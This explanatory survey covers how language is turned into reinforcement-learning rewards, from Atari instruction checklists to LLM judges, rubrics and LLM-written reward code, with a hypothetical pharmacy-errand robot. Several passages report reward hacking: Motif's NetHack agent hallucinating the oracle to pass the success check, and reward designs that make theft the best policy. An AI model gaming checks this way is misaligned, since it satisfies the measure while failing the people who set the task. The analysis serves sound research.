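| Problem | What goes wrong | What a better method would have to show |
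|---|---|---|
| Missing events | The reward leaves out something that people expect the agent to do. | The agent still does it when skipping it would be quicker. |
| False matches | The reward pays for an action that the words do not describe. | The right action earns more than wrong ones with similar descriptions. |
| Wrong amounts | The reward includes the right events, but the numbers still make bad behaviour the best policy. | The agent behaves well in new environments without a person adjusting the numbers. |
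| Growth in size | Longer tasks and new environments need far more stories, training or human work. | The cost stays manageable as tasks become longer and more varied. |
| Self-referential testing | The test repeats the mistakes in the reward, so a bad policy passes. | The agent does well on a measure that played no part in producing its reward. |

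## How do instructions become rewards during training?

An instruction such as "climb down the ladder and get the key" needs less preparation than a collection of stories. Someone writes it for the specific task, so software doesn't have to work out what most storytellers agree on. The remaining problem is judging, during training, how well the agent's behaviour matches the instruction.

The researchers who took up this problem did not build on Quixote, and the papers on stories and the papers on commands barely cite each other. Harrison and colleagues give earlier research on commands a single sentence, which cites work by MacGlashan and others (2015) on grounding English commands. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa, 2017) and *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) cite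 no story research. The closest link is in *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020), which doesn't cite Quixote but does cite *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017), in which Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl used commands to influence an agent's choice of actions.

In 2004, Kuhlmann and others turned written advice into rules that made particular actions more or less likely, as Goyal and colleagues point out. Kaplan and colleagues later thought they were the first to guide reinforcement learning with natural-language instructions, but they had overlooked at least this system.

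### A checklist for an Atari game

Kaplan and colleagues worked on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of ladders, ropes and skulls. The player scores no points until getting the first key, and usually dies from a fall or a skull long before that. A standard learning agent scored 0 after 200 million frames.

The agent receives a list of instructions along with the screen. A trained network checks whether the agent has carried out the current instruction. It turns two consecutive screens into a list of numbers and the instruction into another list of the same length, then multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Training pushes this sum above zero when the screens satisfy the instruction and below zero when they don't. When the sum is positive, the agent gets a small extra reward and moves on to the next instruction.

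This works like a trajectory tree with a single branch, since the agent can't earn the reward for the same instruction on the list twice. But whoever writes the list has to know the route. The first room alone took 21 instructions, including "jump to the rope" and "go to the center of the room".

To make the training data, the researchers played through the game several times and wrote code that recognised objects on the screen and labelled each frame with the commands it satisfied. This produced 15,000 frames for training and 3,000 for validation. When they left the second room out of training, the network still recognised completed instructions there with very few errors.

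After 10 million frames, Kaplan and colleagues' agent scored 500, while the best of the seven other algorithms in their comparison scored 76.4. After 60 million frames, it reached 3,500, compared with 2,500 for the leader of a public ranking. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal because only their agent had instructions. An earlier agent with no instructions but a bonus for exploring reached 6,600 after 100 million frames.

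A preliminary test on the simpler game Breakout shows a danger in this kind of bonus. The researchers rewarded the agent for keeping its paddle under the ball and penalized it for losing a life. Early in training, it scored more than three times as much as an agent without these extras, but by the end it did worse. They suggest that following the ball helps a beginner, but that in later rounds the ball moves faster than the paddle can.

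### LEARN and the action count

Goyal and colleagues chose potential-based shaping, which should leave the best policy unchanged. Their system, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), doesn't use the screen, only how often the agent has taken each of the game's 18 actions. If the agent has moved left six times, jumped left twice and climbed down twice, the action-frequency vector contains 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and fifteen zeros.

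A network reads this vector together with the instruction and gives two probabilities, one that they are related and one that they are not. The difference between them is the potential:

Φ = p(related) − p(unrelated),

and the language reward is γ × Φ(now) − Φ(one step earlier). Suppose the probability of "related" rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The potential then rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and with γ = 0.9 the agent earns 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.34. If the probability drops back on the next step, the agent loses 0.42. A weight, which the researchers tuned on other tasks, sets how much this counts beside the game's own reward.

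To train the network, Goyal and colleagues cut 2,708 three-second clips from 20 recorded human games. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote instructions for the clips, and 6,870 of these remained after a check for useless answers. The software then took random stretches of each clip, counted the actions and paired the counts with the clip's description. For counterexamples, it paired the counts with another clip's description or paired a description with random counts. This produced 160,000 pairs for training and 40,000 for validation, or about 29 for every sentence that a person wrote, so the network saw less language than the number of pairs suggests.

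The test had 15 tasks, each a trip from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal, with a game reward of 1 for arriving. Three people described each route. Over 500,000 steps of training, agents with the language reward completed 1,529 trips on average, and agents without it completed 903. Goyal and colleagues call this a 60% improvement, although their figures give 69%. Agents with the language reward needed about 358,000 steps to complete 903 trips.

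These averages depend heavily on the easy tasks, where an agent can finish thousands of trips. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) reproduces curves in which the language reward raised the total on one ladder-climbing task from about 6,000 trips to nearly 12,000. Averaged over all 15 tasks, that increase accounts for roughly 400 of the 626 extra trips. The count of tasks is more informative. With the language reward, agents learned significantly faster on 11 tasks, slower on 1 and at about the same speed on 3.

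The task that got worse involved the word "jump". Jumps in the game usually go with a move to the left or right, and people say "jump" whether the agent jumps left, jumps right or just jumps, so the network never learned what the word referred to. In another task, two workers told the agent to go left and then down the ladder, but the third left out the ladder and mentioned only going left under the skulls. With the third description, the language reward tended to fall as the agent climbed down more often. Agents learned significantly faster with the first two descriptions but not with the third. This is a milder form of the missing-event problem, because the game still rewarded the agent for reaching the goal.

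Goyal and colleagues also added random noise to the potential on one task and found that the language reward still helped. This suggests that the method can tolerate random errors, which tend to cancel out over many steps, but the test doesn't cover consistent errors, such as a misunderstanding of "jump" that pushes the agent the same way every time.

### Adding the screen and the order of events

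An action count is the same for "jump, then climb down" and "climb down, then jump". It also doesn't show whether the agent jumped over the skull or somewhere else in the room. Goyal and colleagues list both limitations, and suggest that action counts worked as well as they did because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction.

PixL2R replaces the counts with video. The agent is a simulated robot arm that has to press a button, turn a tap or open a window, and its movements vary continuously, so there are no separate actions to count. The network processes frames from three cameras in order. During training, as more of the task is completed, the target score moves towards 1 if the description fits and towards −1 if it doesn't. The network's score then serves as the potential.

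The counterexamples are chosen to reduce false matches. If the robot presses a button in a scene that also contains a tap, the software pairs the video with a description of turning the tap. The network therefore can't succeed just by checking whether the object in the sentence is on the table. Quixote's word vectors had no such training, so "pick up" could be matched with "purchase".

Goyal and colleagues collected 520 descriptions for 13 tasks and tested the reward on 16 new arrangements of the objects. They chose these 16 out of 39 because hand-written intermediate rewards helped there, so the results are weak evidence about tasks that were too hard for such rewards. Adding the language reward to the hand-written one raised the average number of successes from 79.4 to 126.9. The gain disappeared when the network averaged the frames, which discarded their order, and successes fell to 78.4.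 A version that used only the latest frame reached 133.5. The arm's position is often enough to show progress, but averaging all its positions hides which way it's moving.

The method is somewhat circular because it requires a working reward or a set of demonstrations before it can produce rewards from language. To obtain videos of the robot succeeding, Goyal and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 1,300 arrangements, using the hand-written rewards that came with the benchmark. They note that human demonstrations would also work. The tests used the same 13 tasks as the training, so they don't show that the network could handle a new one.

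Cao and colleagues developed Ext-LEARN, which again uses images from the screen in Montezuma's Revenge. It takes 15 frames from each clip, processes the instruction with BERT, a language model that represents each word according to its context, and learns to match the frames with the instruction. Agents using Ext-LEARN completed about 1,760 trips, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN. But Ext-LEARN correctly classified only 67% of video and instruction pairs, whereas LEARN had reached about 82%.

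It seems odd that a less accurate model should train a better agent. One possible reason is that Ext-LEARN's test was harder, since its counterexamples came from other moments in the same game, while some of LEARN's were random vectors. The agent's gain may also be partly luck. Cao and colleagues report no significance test for it, and they give the number of training pairs as 12,000 in one place and 160,000 in another. The gain is weak evidence that using screen images helps, and PixL2R provides better evidence.

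### Faster learning or a different goal?

Quixote's rewards had to change the best policy by making honest shopping earn more reward than theft. In LEARN and PixL2R, the game or benchmark already defines success, so the instruction should only help the agent find the best policy sooner, without changing which policy is best. LEARN's agents often had better policies after 500,000 steps than agents trained without language, but this is compatible with that aim, since the agents without language may not have finished learning.

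The shaping theorem covers potentials that depend on the current state. LEARN's potential depends on all the agent's past actions, so the same spot on a ladder can have different potentials depending on what the agent did before reaching it. In an appendix, Goyal and colleagues add the action counts to the state. Each enlarged state then has a single potential, so the theorem applies, and they show that a best policy for the original game remains best. They acknowledge that other best policies may depend on the counts. This is harmless because those policies earn just as much reward from the game itself.

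The end of the episode is more of a problem, because the guarantee also requires the final potential to be zero. The published formulas for LEARN and PixL2R don't set it to zero at the last step. If the experiments followed these formulas literally, an agent that finished after N steps kept a bonus or penalty of γᴺ × Φ(whole trip), depending on how well its behaviour fitted the instruction.

In the pharmacy errand, for example, suppose the task reward is still 10 for coming home with the medicine, with γ = 0.9, and the instruction is "wait your turn, ask and pay". The potential starts at 0 and ends at 1 for the honest customer and −1 for the thief.

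| Language reward | Buying | Stealing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.56 | 8.10 |
| Final potential set to zero | 6.56 | 8.10 |
| Final potential kept, weight 1 | 7.15 | 7.37 |
| Final potential kept, weight 2 | 7.74 | 6.64 |

The instruction can make the robot honest only if the guarantee doesn't hold and someone picks a large enough weight. Picking that weight is the old problem of setting the amounts. The effect shrinks on longer trips. With a γ of 0.99, less than 1% of the final potential remains after 500 steps, PixL2R's limit for an episode, so the guarantee probably held closely enough in these experiments. It wouldn't be safe to rely on for short tasks with a heavily weighted language reward.

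### When behaviour only resembles the instruction

Researchers can start from a model that already connects pictures with words instead of training a network on descriptions of one game. CLIP, for example, learned from images paired with text and turns a picture and a sentence into vectors. The reward can be the cosine similarity between these vectors. Quixote used the same measure for word vectors, but Kaplan and colleagues had avoided it because one screen can satisfy several instructions, and cosine similarity lowers the score for each of them.

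Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that such rewards often made agents worse. They argue that the cosine gives too much weight to shared words and too little to completeness and order. It therefore treats "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" as similar, and may give a high score for picking up a tool when the instruction was to pick it up and then fix a machine. When the researchers reversed recordings, negated instructions, cut off half of a pair or swapped its parts, the scores stayed high even though the behaviour no longer matched the words.

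They then trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge, a maze-like world called Minigrid, and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Each agent had a list of expert instructions. The table gives the agents' scores when trained with the reward that compares only the current frame with the instruction. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between games.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
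|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With a novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| With image-text similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With corrected similarity | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| With corrected similarity and a novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The uncorrected similarity reward did worse than using no language in every game. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents even received it for falling off cliffs. Huang and colleagues call this version Pixl2R, but unlike the original, it uses cosine similarity, takes a single frame as input, and keeps giving reward while the score is above a threshold, up to a cap. The original rewarded only changes in potential, so an agent that entered a spot with a falsely high score would have lost the reward on leaving. The poor results are therefore evidence against using similarity scores directly as rewards, and less clear evidence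 against potential-based shaping.

Huang and colleagues argue that rewarding the wrong behaviour (a false positive) does more harm than failing to reward the right one (a false negative). An agent that misses a reward has to keep searching, as it would have without the language, whereas a false reward gives it something else to pursue. To test this, they replaced the image model with a perfect judge and introduced errors on purpose. In one version they removed a share of the correct rewards, and in the other they kept all the correct rewards but scattered small one-off rewards over the same share of the map. Agents did worse with the scattered rewards.

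The same error rate produces different numbers of errors in the two versions, though. If a map has 1,000 locations and 10 of them are subgoals, an error rate of 20% means 2 missing rewards in one version and about 200 false ones in the other. The experiment shows that many small false rewards can do more harm than a few large omissions, but not that one false reward does more harm than one missed reward. Huang and colleagues caution that their tasks had extremely rare rewards, which may exaggerate the harm, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour sometimes helps an agent explore.

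Their correction, BiMI, gives the reward only once, and only if the similarity passes a high threshold set from examples of correct behaviour. It also reduces the reward according to how often the instruction has recently seemed fulfilled. If "climb the ladder" has recently passed the threshold 30% of the time, the agent receives 0.7 instead of 1. As the table shows, BiMI tripled the Minigrid score and worked well with the novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, it made the similarity reward perform worse, and even with the novelty bonus the agent scored well below one without instructions.

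By 2026, researchers were using larger models to watch robots and grade them directly, but the models still sometimes rewarded failure and marked down success. *RoboReward* (2026) examined Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have put it, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully pulled a drawer open.

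*VLAW* (2026) found that a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. *VLAW* therefore counted a run as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled runs, this substantially reduced false positives. A stricter threshold can only increase the number of real successes that the model misses, so it is worthwhile only where false rewards do more damage than missed ones.

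## How can a language model score an agent's behaviour?

Large language models can often apply ordinary words such as "stubborn" or "fair" after a few examples or none. Researchers have used this ability to score whole episodes, single events in a long game, and text written by other language models.

### A yes or no for the whole episode

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, wanted to let people train an agent towards aims that are hard to put into a formula, such as being a "versatile" negotiator. Their prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the user's aim, a text version of the episode, and a question asking whether the episode meets the aim. The user writes the aim once, before training, either as a phrase or as a few examples with answers. For each task, the researchers wrote by hand one small program that turns each episode into text and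 another that turns the model's reply into a reward of 1 or 0.

The experiments used a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in three kinds of game. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the agent accepts or rejects the offer. If the agent rejects it, neither player gets anything. The agent was meant to follow a rule such as rejecting any share below 30%, and the prompt gave examples without stating the rule. In the matrix games, which include the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each make one choice and a table gives their payoffs. The prompt named a well-known aim, such as the greatest total welfare, and gave no examples. In DealOrNoDeal, the agent negotiates over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps, and the prompt used three examples to convey a style such as "stubborn" or "competitive".

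To check the verdicts, the researchers wrote an exact rule for each aim, which the language model was not given. For example, a negotiator counts as stubborn if it keeps repeating the same proposal. The table gives averages over the aims in each game. The baseline is a small model trained on the same examples, except in the matrix games, where it is GPT-3 without the aim in its prompt.

| Game | Correct verdicts: baseline | Correct verdicts: GPT-3 | Agent's accuracy: baseline | Agent's accuracy: GPT-3 | Agent's accuracy: exact rule |
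|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

GPT-3's main advantage was needing very little data. With ten examples of the Ultimatum Game, the small model did about as well as GPT-3. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the small model, which couldn't read the explanation, got worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy also fell, by about 32%. In the negotiation task, the small model would have needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3.

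The matrix games gave weaker results. The agents did better than the verdicts because a verdict counted as wrong if it included even one incorrect outcome, while an agent could succeed by learning a single correct one. When Kwon and colleagues shuffled which payoffs went with which actions, accuracy fell for most aims. They suspect that GPT-3 had seen the standard versions of these games in its training data. If so, its judgement may be less reliable in an environment that nobody has written about.

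They also ran a small study with ten people, who each chose a style, such as "polite" or "ambitious", and labelled three negotiations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the participants rated the agent trained on their labels 3.72 on average, and an agent trained on the reversed labels 1.56. Unlike the consistency test in Robbery World, these ratings measure behaviour separately from the reward, but an agent trained to do the opposite is easy to beat.

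### A scorer for the pharmacy errand

A hypothetical version of the pharmacy errand illustrates what such a scorer can and can't judge. Suppose the aim in the prompt is "fetch the medicine as a considerate customer would". The honest robot's log reads "walked to the pharmacy, waited behind one customer, asked for the medicine, paid, walked home", and the thief's reads "walked to the pharmacy, took the medicine off the shelf, walked home". A capable language model should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, without anyone having to match each event to an action or write a rule against theft.

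If the verdict is the only reward, the designer doesn't have to set a penalty either. With γ = 0.9, buying is worth 0.66 and stealing 0. When the wait grows from one turn to eleven, buying is still worth 0.23, so it remains the best policy. But if the designer adds the verdict to the original reward of 10 for coming home, they have to choose how much a "yes" is worth. For buying to be better than stealing, it must be worth more than 2.35 with a one-turn wait and more than 25.4 with an eleven-turn wait.

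Suppose the log records only where the robot is and whether it has the medicine. Buying the medicine and stealing it then produce the same text, "arrived at the pharmacy, has the medicine, arrived home". If the language model assumes that customers usually pay and answers "yes" to both, stealing earns 0.81 and buying earns 0.66, so the robot learns to steal. If the model answers "no" to both, the robot learns nothing. A more capable model can't solve this, because the log doesn't record whether the robot paid.

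A log that records "got the medicine" for both buying and stealing would cause the same problem. This repeats Quixote's false match, but the mistake is now in the program that writes the log. Whoever writes that program still has to know the environment and decide in advance which facts matter.

### Which action earned the verdict?

A verdict at the end of an episode also gives the agent little information about what it did right. Suppose the robot has four possible actions at each of five steps, and only one sequence counts as an honest trip. If it acts at random, it will complete that sequence about once in 1,024 attempts. Every other attempt earns 0, whether the robot stole the medicine or did everything correctly except pay.

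A "yes" is also ambiguous. If the robot wandered to the bank for no reason before an otherwise honest trip, the reward for the trip makes the detour more likely too. The robot can learn that the detour was useless only by comparing many trips with and without it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It was less of a problem for Quixote, because its trajectory tree rewarded each event as it happened.

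One negotiation result shows why accurate verdicts may not be enough. For the "versatile" style, the small model's verdicts were about as accurate as GPT-3's, but it achieved this by answering "no" 96% of the time, although "no" was the correct answer for only about 70% of the negotiations. Its agent almost never received a reward for behaving correctly, so it did much worse than GPT-3's.

Judging each step separately would help. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which judging single reasoning steps trained language models substantially better than judging final answers. It adds that such judgments are expensive and hard to define when nobody can say whether an intermediate step is correct. Entering the pharmacy, for example, is the correct step for both a customer and a thief.

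### Motif compares events in pairs

In the computer game NetHack, the player explores a dungeon that is different in every game, fights monsters and collects useful objects. Winning takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps, so a log of a full game was far too long for the language models of 2023. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game shows a short message such as "The door opens." *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used these messages as descriptions of single events and asked a language model to compare them in pairs.

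The researchers first trained an ordinary agent for a billion steps to maximize the game score, and recorded some of its games during training. They then drew 500,000 pairs of screens from about 10 million recorded ones. Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, compared the messages from the two screens in each pair and picked the better one, or neither.

A much smaller network then learned to give each message a score, r, that agreed with these choices. The scores of two messages, a and b, determine the probability that a beats b:

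P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) ÷ [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))].

Training adjusts the scores to make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible. The loss for one pair is

−log P(a beats b), if Llama 2 chose a, or

−½ × [log P(a beats b) + log P(b beats a)], if it chose neither.

Suppose the network gives "The door opens." a score of 2 and "It's solid stone.", the message for walking into rock, a score of 1. The predicted probability that the door message is preferred is then 0.73. If Llama 2 chose the door message, the loss is 0.31. If it chose the stone message, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order. If it chose neither, the loss is smallest when the scores are equal. Once the network has learned the scores, the agent can train on them without querying Llama 2 again. Transferring a large model's judgements to a smaller model that needs less compute is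 called distillation.

Comparisons show which of two events is better, but not how much reward either should earn, since adding 100 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Klissarov and colleagues therefore put the scores on a standard scale, removed the reward for the lower half, and divided what remained by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game. If this count includes the current appearance, the second appearance earns an eighth of the first reward and the third earns a twenty-seventh, so repeating an event can never earn more than about 1.2 times the first reward in total. Without this division, agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to interact with armour and weapons they couldn't use in this version of the game.

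Agents trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. Agents trained with Motif also reached the third and fourth levels of the dungeon in tasks where agents rewarded only for getting there never succeeded. One likely reason is that Llama 2 favoured events that tend to lead to progress. The agent gets a reward as soon as it opens a door, long before it finds anything on the other side, which makes credit assignment much easier.

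The rewards also led to different styles of play. The agent trained on the score hurried down into levels it was too weak to survive, while Motif's agent fought more monsters and lived longer. Players start with a pet, and killing it raises the score. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games and Motif's agent in about 33%, although the second figure varied a lot between training runs.

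Motif still relied on the game's score. The recorded games came from agents that had trained on it, and the standard prompt told Llama 2 to prefer play that raises it, for instance by killing monsters or collecting gold. The reward also worked well when the prompt left out this hint, but the recordings were the same. The experiment shows that Llama 2's preferences could turn those recordings into a better reward than the score itself.

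The preferences were not always well founded. Klissarov and colleagues reproduce an answer in which Llama 2 prefers a message about a staircase and a helmet to "It's solid stone", partly because the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, although the message describes the staircase as going up. Llama 2 also tended to favour longer messages.

### Dreaming of the oracle

In the hardest task, the agent earned a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. With Motif's reward added, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but it hardly ever left the first level.

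Instead, the agent waited, often for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. Then it approached another monster without attacking and tried to stay alive until that monster happened to look like the oracle. This completed the task because the game's check for success depended only on how a nearby character appeared.

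Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately can lead to bad behaviour when added together. The term slightly understates the flaw in the oracle reward, which was always open to this trick. Agents trained on that reward alone never learned to survive long enough to find it. Adding Motif's reward taught agents to survive, which let them exploit the flaw. A better reward from a language model can therefore make an existing flaw in the task reward more dangerous.

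When the researchers changed the check so that hallucinated oracles no longer counted, Motif still solved the task, but less often. Rewording the prompt with almost the same meaning led the agent to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. Rewording made no significant difference when the goal was a high score, so a test on that task would not have revealed the effect of wording.

### Labelling events during training

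Motif can't start until another agent has produced a varied set of recordings. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduces ONI, a system built to remove this requirement by labelling messages while the agent is learning. A smaller Llama model runs on a separate machine and marks messages as helpful or unhelpful while the agent keeps playing. Over 2 billion steps, it labelled about 810,000 messages, or roughly 0.04% of what the agent saw. At that speed, labelling every step would have taken more than five years.

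To cover the remaining steps, ONI can train a classifier to predict the labels. This version matched Motif on the score and on reaching the third and fourth levels, but not on finding the oracle. A simple table of labelled messages did nearly as well, probably because the same messages appear often early in the game. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels, agents using the table did much worse, but those using the classifier did not. Ranking pairs, as in Motif, was not significantly better than using "helpful" and "unhelpful" labels.

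In another test, they trained agents towards two opposite goals, "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold". A reward based on simple word vectors produced two agents that behaved almost identically, because the goals contain nearly the same words. For much the same reason, Quixote's software had confused buying drugs with picking them up. A language model that reads the whole sentence should make this kind of mistake less often, and ONI's agents did concentrate on different things.

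### Grading text against principles and rubrics

If the agent is a language model that answers questions, its behaviour is already text, so nobody has to write a log. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained such an assistant at the AI company Anthropic. They wrote roughly ten principles, had a language model pick the better of two answers by one of these principles, and trained a preference model on its choices, as Motif later did for NetHack. The preference model supplied the reward for harmlessness, while people still labelled helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human judgements of harm, although the researchers acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

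A general principle doesn't specify what a good answer to a particular medical question should contain. A rubric does this with a list of criteria for that question, such as "recommends seeing a doctor within 24 hours". Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. A second model checks each criterion, and the reward is

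sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria ÷ sum of all the weights.

An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Avoiding a common mistake has a weight of 0.9. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. That version did best overall, and Gunjal and colleagues note that fixed weights can be brittle.

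Suppose a rubric for the pharmacy errand lists bringing the medicine home (1), paying (1), waiting in line (0.7) and asking politely (0.3). The thief satisfies only the first criterion and gets 1 of 3 possible points, or 0.33. After discounting, theft is worth 0.27 and the purchase 0.66. But with the eleven-turn wait, the purchase is worth only 0.23, so stealing is again the best policy. Partial credit gives the agent more to learn from than a "yes" or "no", but it brings back the problem of choosing the reward amounts.

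In the main experiment, rubrics improved the results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, by up to 31% compared with a judge that simply gave each answer a mark. A second experiment shows where such gains came from:

| Reward used in training | Score on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|
| Overall mark | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
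| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points without any rubric, and replacing the overall mark with a rubric based on that answer added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method clearly beat an overall mark given with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. In the main experiment, the model that judged the answers during training also graded them on HealthBench, so any bias in its scoring could have affected both the training and the results. Multiple-choice science questions with known answers provided a more independent test, with a gain of up to 7%.

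By 2026, researchers were working on better ways to combine the verdicts and on smaller judges. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole pattern of passes and failures as evidence of an answer's quality, instead of adding up points. This raised the average score across four sets of questions by 1.7 points over a standard training method. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a judge of only 1.7 billion parameters and raised its rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long. These scores measure how well the answers satisfy the rubrics, so they can't reveal criteria the rubrics left out.

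A rubric can also become less useful as the model improves. Gunjal and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to each question and trained it on how the rewards compared within that group. If all 16 answers satisfy the same criteria, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. *EvoRubrics* (2026) therefore trains a second model to write new rubrics as the answers improve, so the reward function changes during training.

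## How does a language model write a reward function as code?

The language model writes the reward function as a program before each training run starts, and the training software runs that program after every action. A language-model scorer, by contrast, has to judge the agent's behaviour throughout training or teach a smaller network to do so. People can also read the program, which they can't do with a trained network.

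Three systems, all using OpenAI's GPT-4, gave the model increasing freedom in writing the reward. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) wrote the parts of the reward and let the model set the numbers. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) let it write the whole function from a tidy description of the environment. In *EUREKA*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave it the environment's source code and let it improve its rewards by trial and error.

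### Filling in the numbers

Yu and colleagues worked with two simulated robots, one with four legs and one with an arm and a hand. They wrote a list of reward terms, each of which compares something measurable with a target. In the simplest case the reward is

R = −Σ weight × |measured value − target value|,

summed over the chosen terms. If the target for body height is 0.5 metres and the weight is 2, a robot at 0.3 metres gets −0.4 and a robot at the right height gets 0. GPT-4 chooses the terms, targets and weights.

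A language model first turns an instruction such as "sit down" into a description of the pose by filling in a form, then turns the completed form into code. When Yu and colleagues removed the first step, the model often rewarded an open drawer but omitted a reward for moving the hand to the handle. The story experiments had the same missing-event problem, except that here it was the language model that left out the obvious step.

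The robots' movements came from a planner rather than a learned policy. The planner searched for the movements with the highest reward and revised its plan at every step, so a person could watch the result and correct it immediately. Four successive instructions got the four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk. Across 17 tasks, the system completed 90%, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model combined ready-made skills.

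The fixed terms made the system more stable but less flexible. Each type of robot body needed its own hand-written form, and the reward couldn't change over time. To get the robot to put an apple in a drawer, the user gave the commands one by one, so the user set the order of the steps.

### Writing the whole function

Text2Reward removes the fixed list. The prompt describes the robot and the objects as Python classes and lists mathematical functions the code can use. GPT-4 then writes a dense reward function, which gives the agent some reward on most steps. The software runs the code and returns any error messages to GPT-4. This feedback reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero.

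The model can write "if" statements, so the reward can have stages. A robot learning to lift a cube might first earn reward for approaching it, then for gripping it, and only then for raising it. But GPT-4 often added up the rewards for all the stages, even when the prompt told it not to, and this worked less well. It used stages more clearly when the prompt included one expert-written reward function for a different task.

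Xie and colleagues compared these rewards with expert-written ones on 17 robot-arm tasks, and the generated rewards did about as well or better on 13. In one door-opening task, a generated reward did better partly because it left out the expert's last stage, holding the door steady. This made the policy easier to learn but slightly changed how it finished the task, which is an improvement only if the door doesn't need to stay still.

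After each training run, a person can watch a video and comment. The instruction "lie down" left unclear which way up a four-legged robot should lie, and one sentence of feedback clarified this. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when the first version of the reward was already fairly good, but helped less when it was poor. The researchers wrote these comments themselves, looking only at the videos and learning curves, so the experiment doesn't show how well an outsider would do at giving feedback.

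### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka needs no human comments, but it needs a fitness function, F, which is a trusted measure of task success. For a humanoid robot that has to run, F is the distance it covers at each step. For a robot opening a cabinet, F is 1 if the door is open far enough and 0 otherwise. F often gives a signal too rarely to train on directly, but Eureka can use it to compare policies after training.

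GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the source code that produces the agent's observations. The search then works like this:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently.
2. The software trains a new policy on each function that runs without errors and measures the policy with F.
3. It picks the function with the highest F and writes a summary of how its training went.
4. GPT-4 reads the function and the summary, and writes 16 new versions.
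5. After five rounds, the search returns the best function from any round.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, because a single search can get stuck on a mediocre idea. The five searches together produced up to 400 candidate functions per task.

Writing 16 functions at once also protects against faulty code. If half of all programs crashed, the chance that all 16 would crash is 1 in 65,536. In every environment, at least one of the first 16 ran. Later rounds also helped. When GPT-4 wrote 32 functions in one round, the best of them did worse than the best from two rounds of 16.

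The summary in step 3 is called reward reflection. Every reward function must report its components separately, and the software records their values, along with F, at regular intervals during training. GPT-4's prompt includes instructions to rewrite the function if success stays near zero, to change or drop a component whose value hardly varies, and to rescale one that is much larger than the others.

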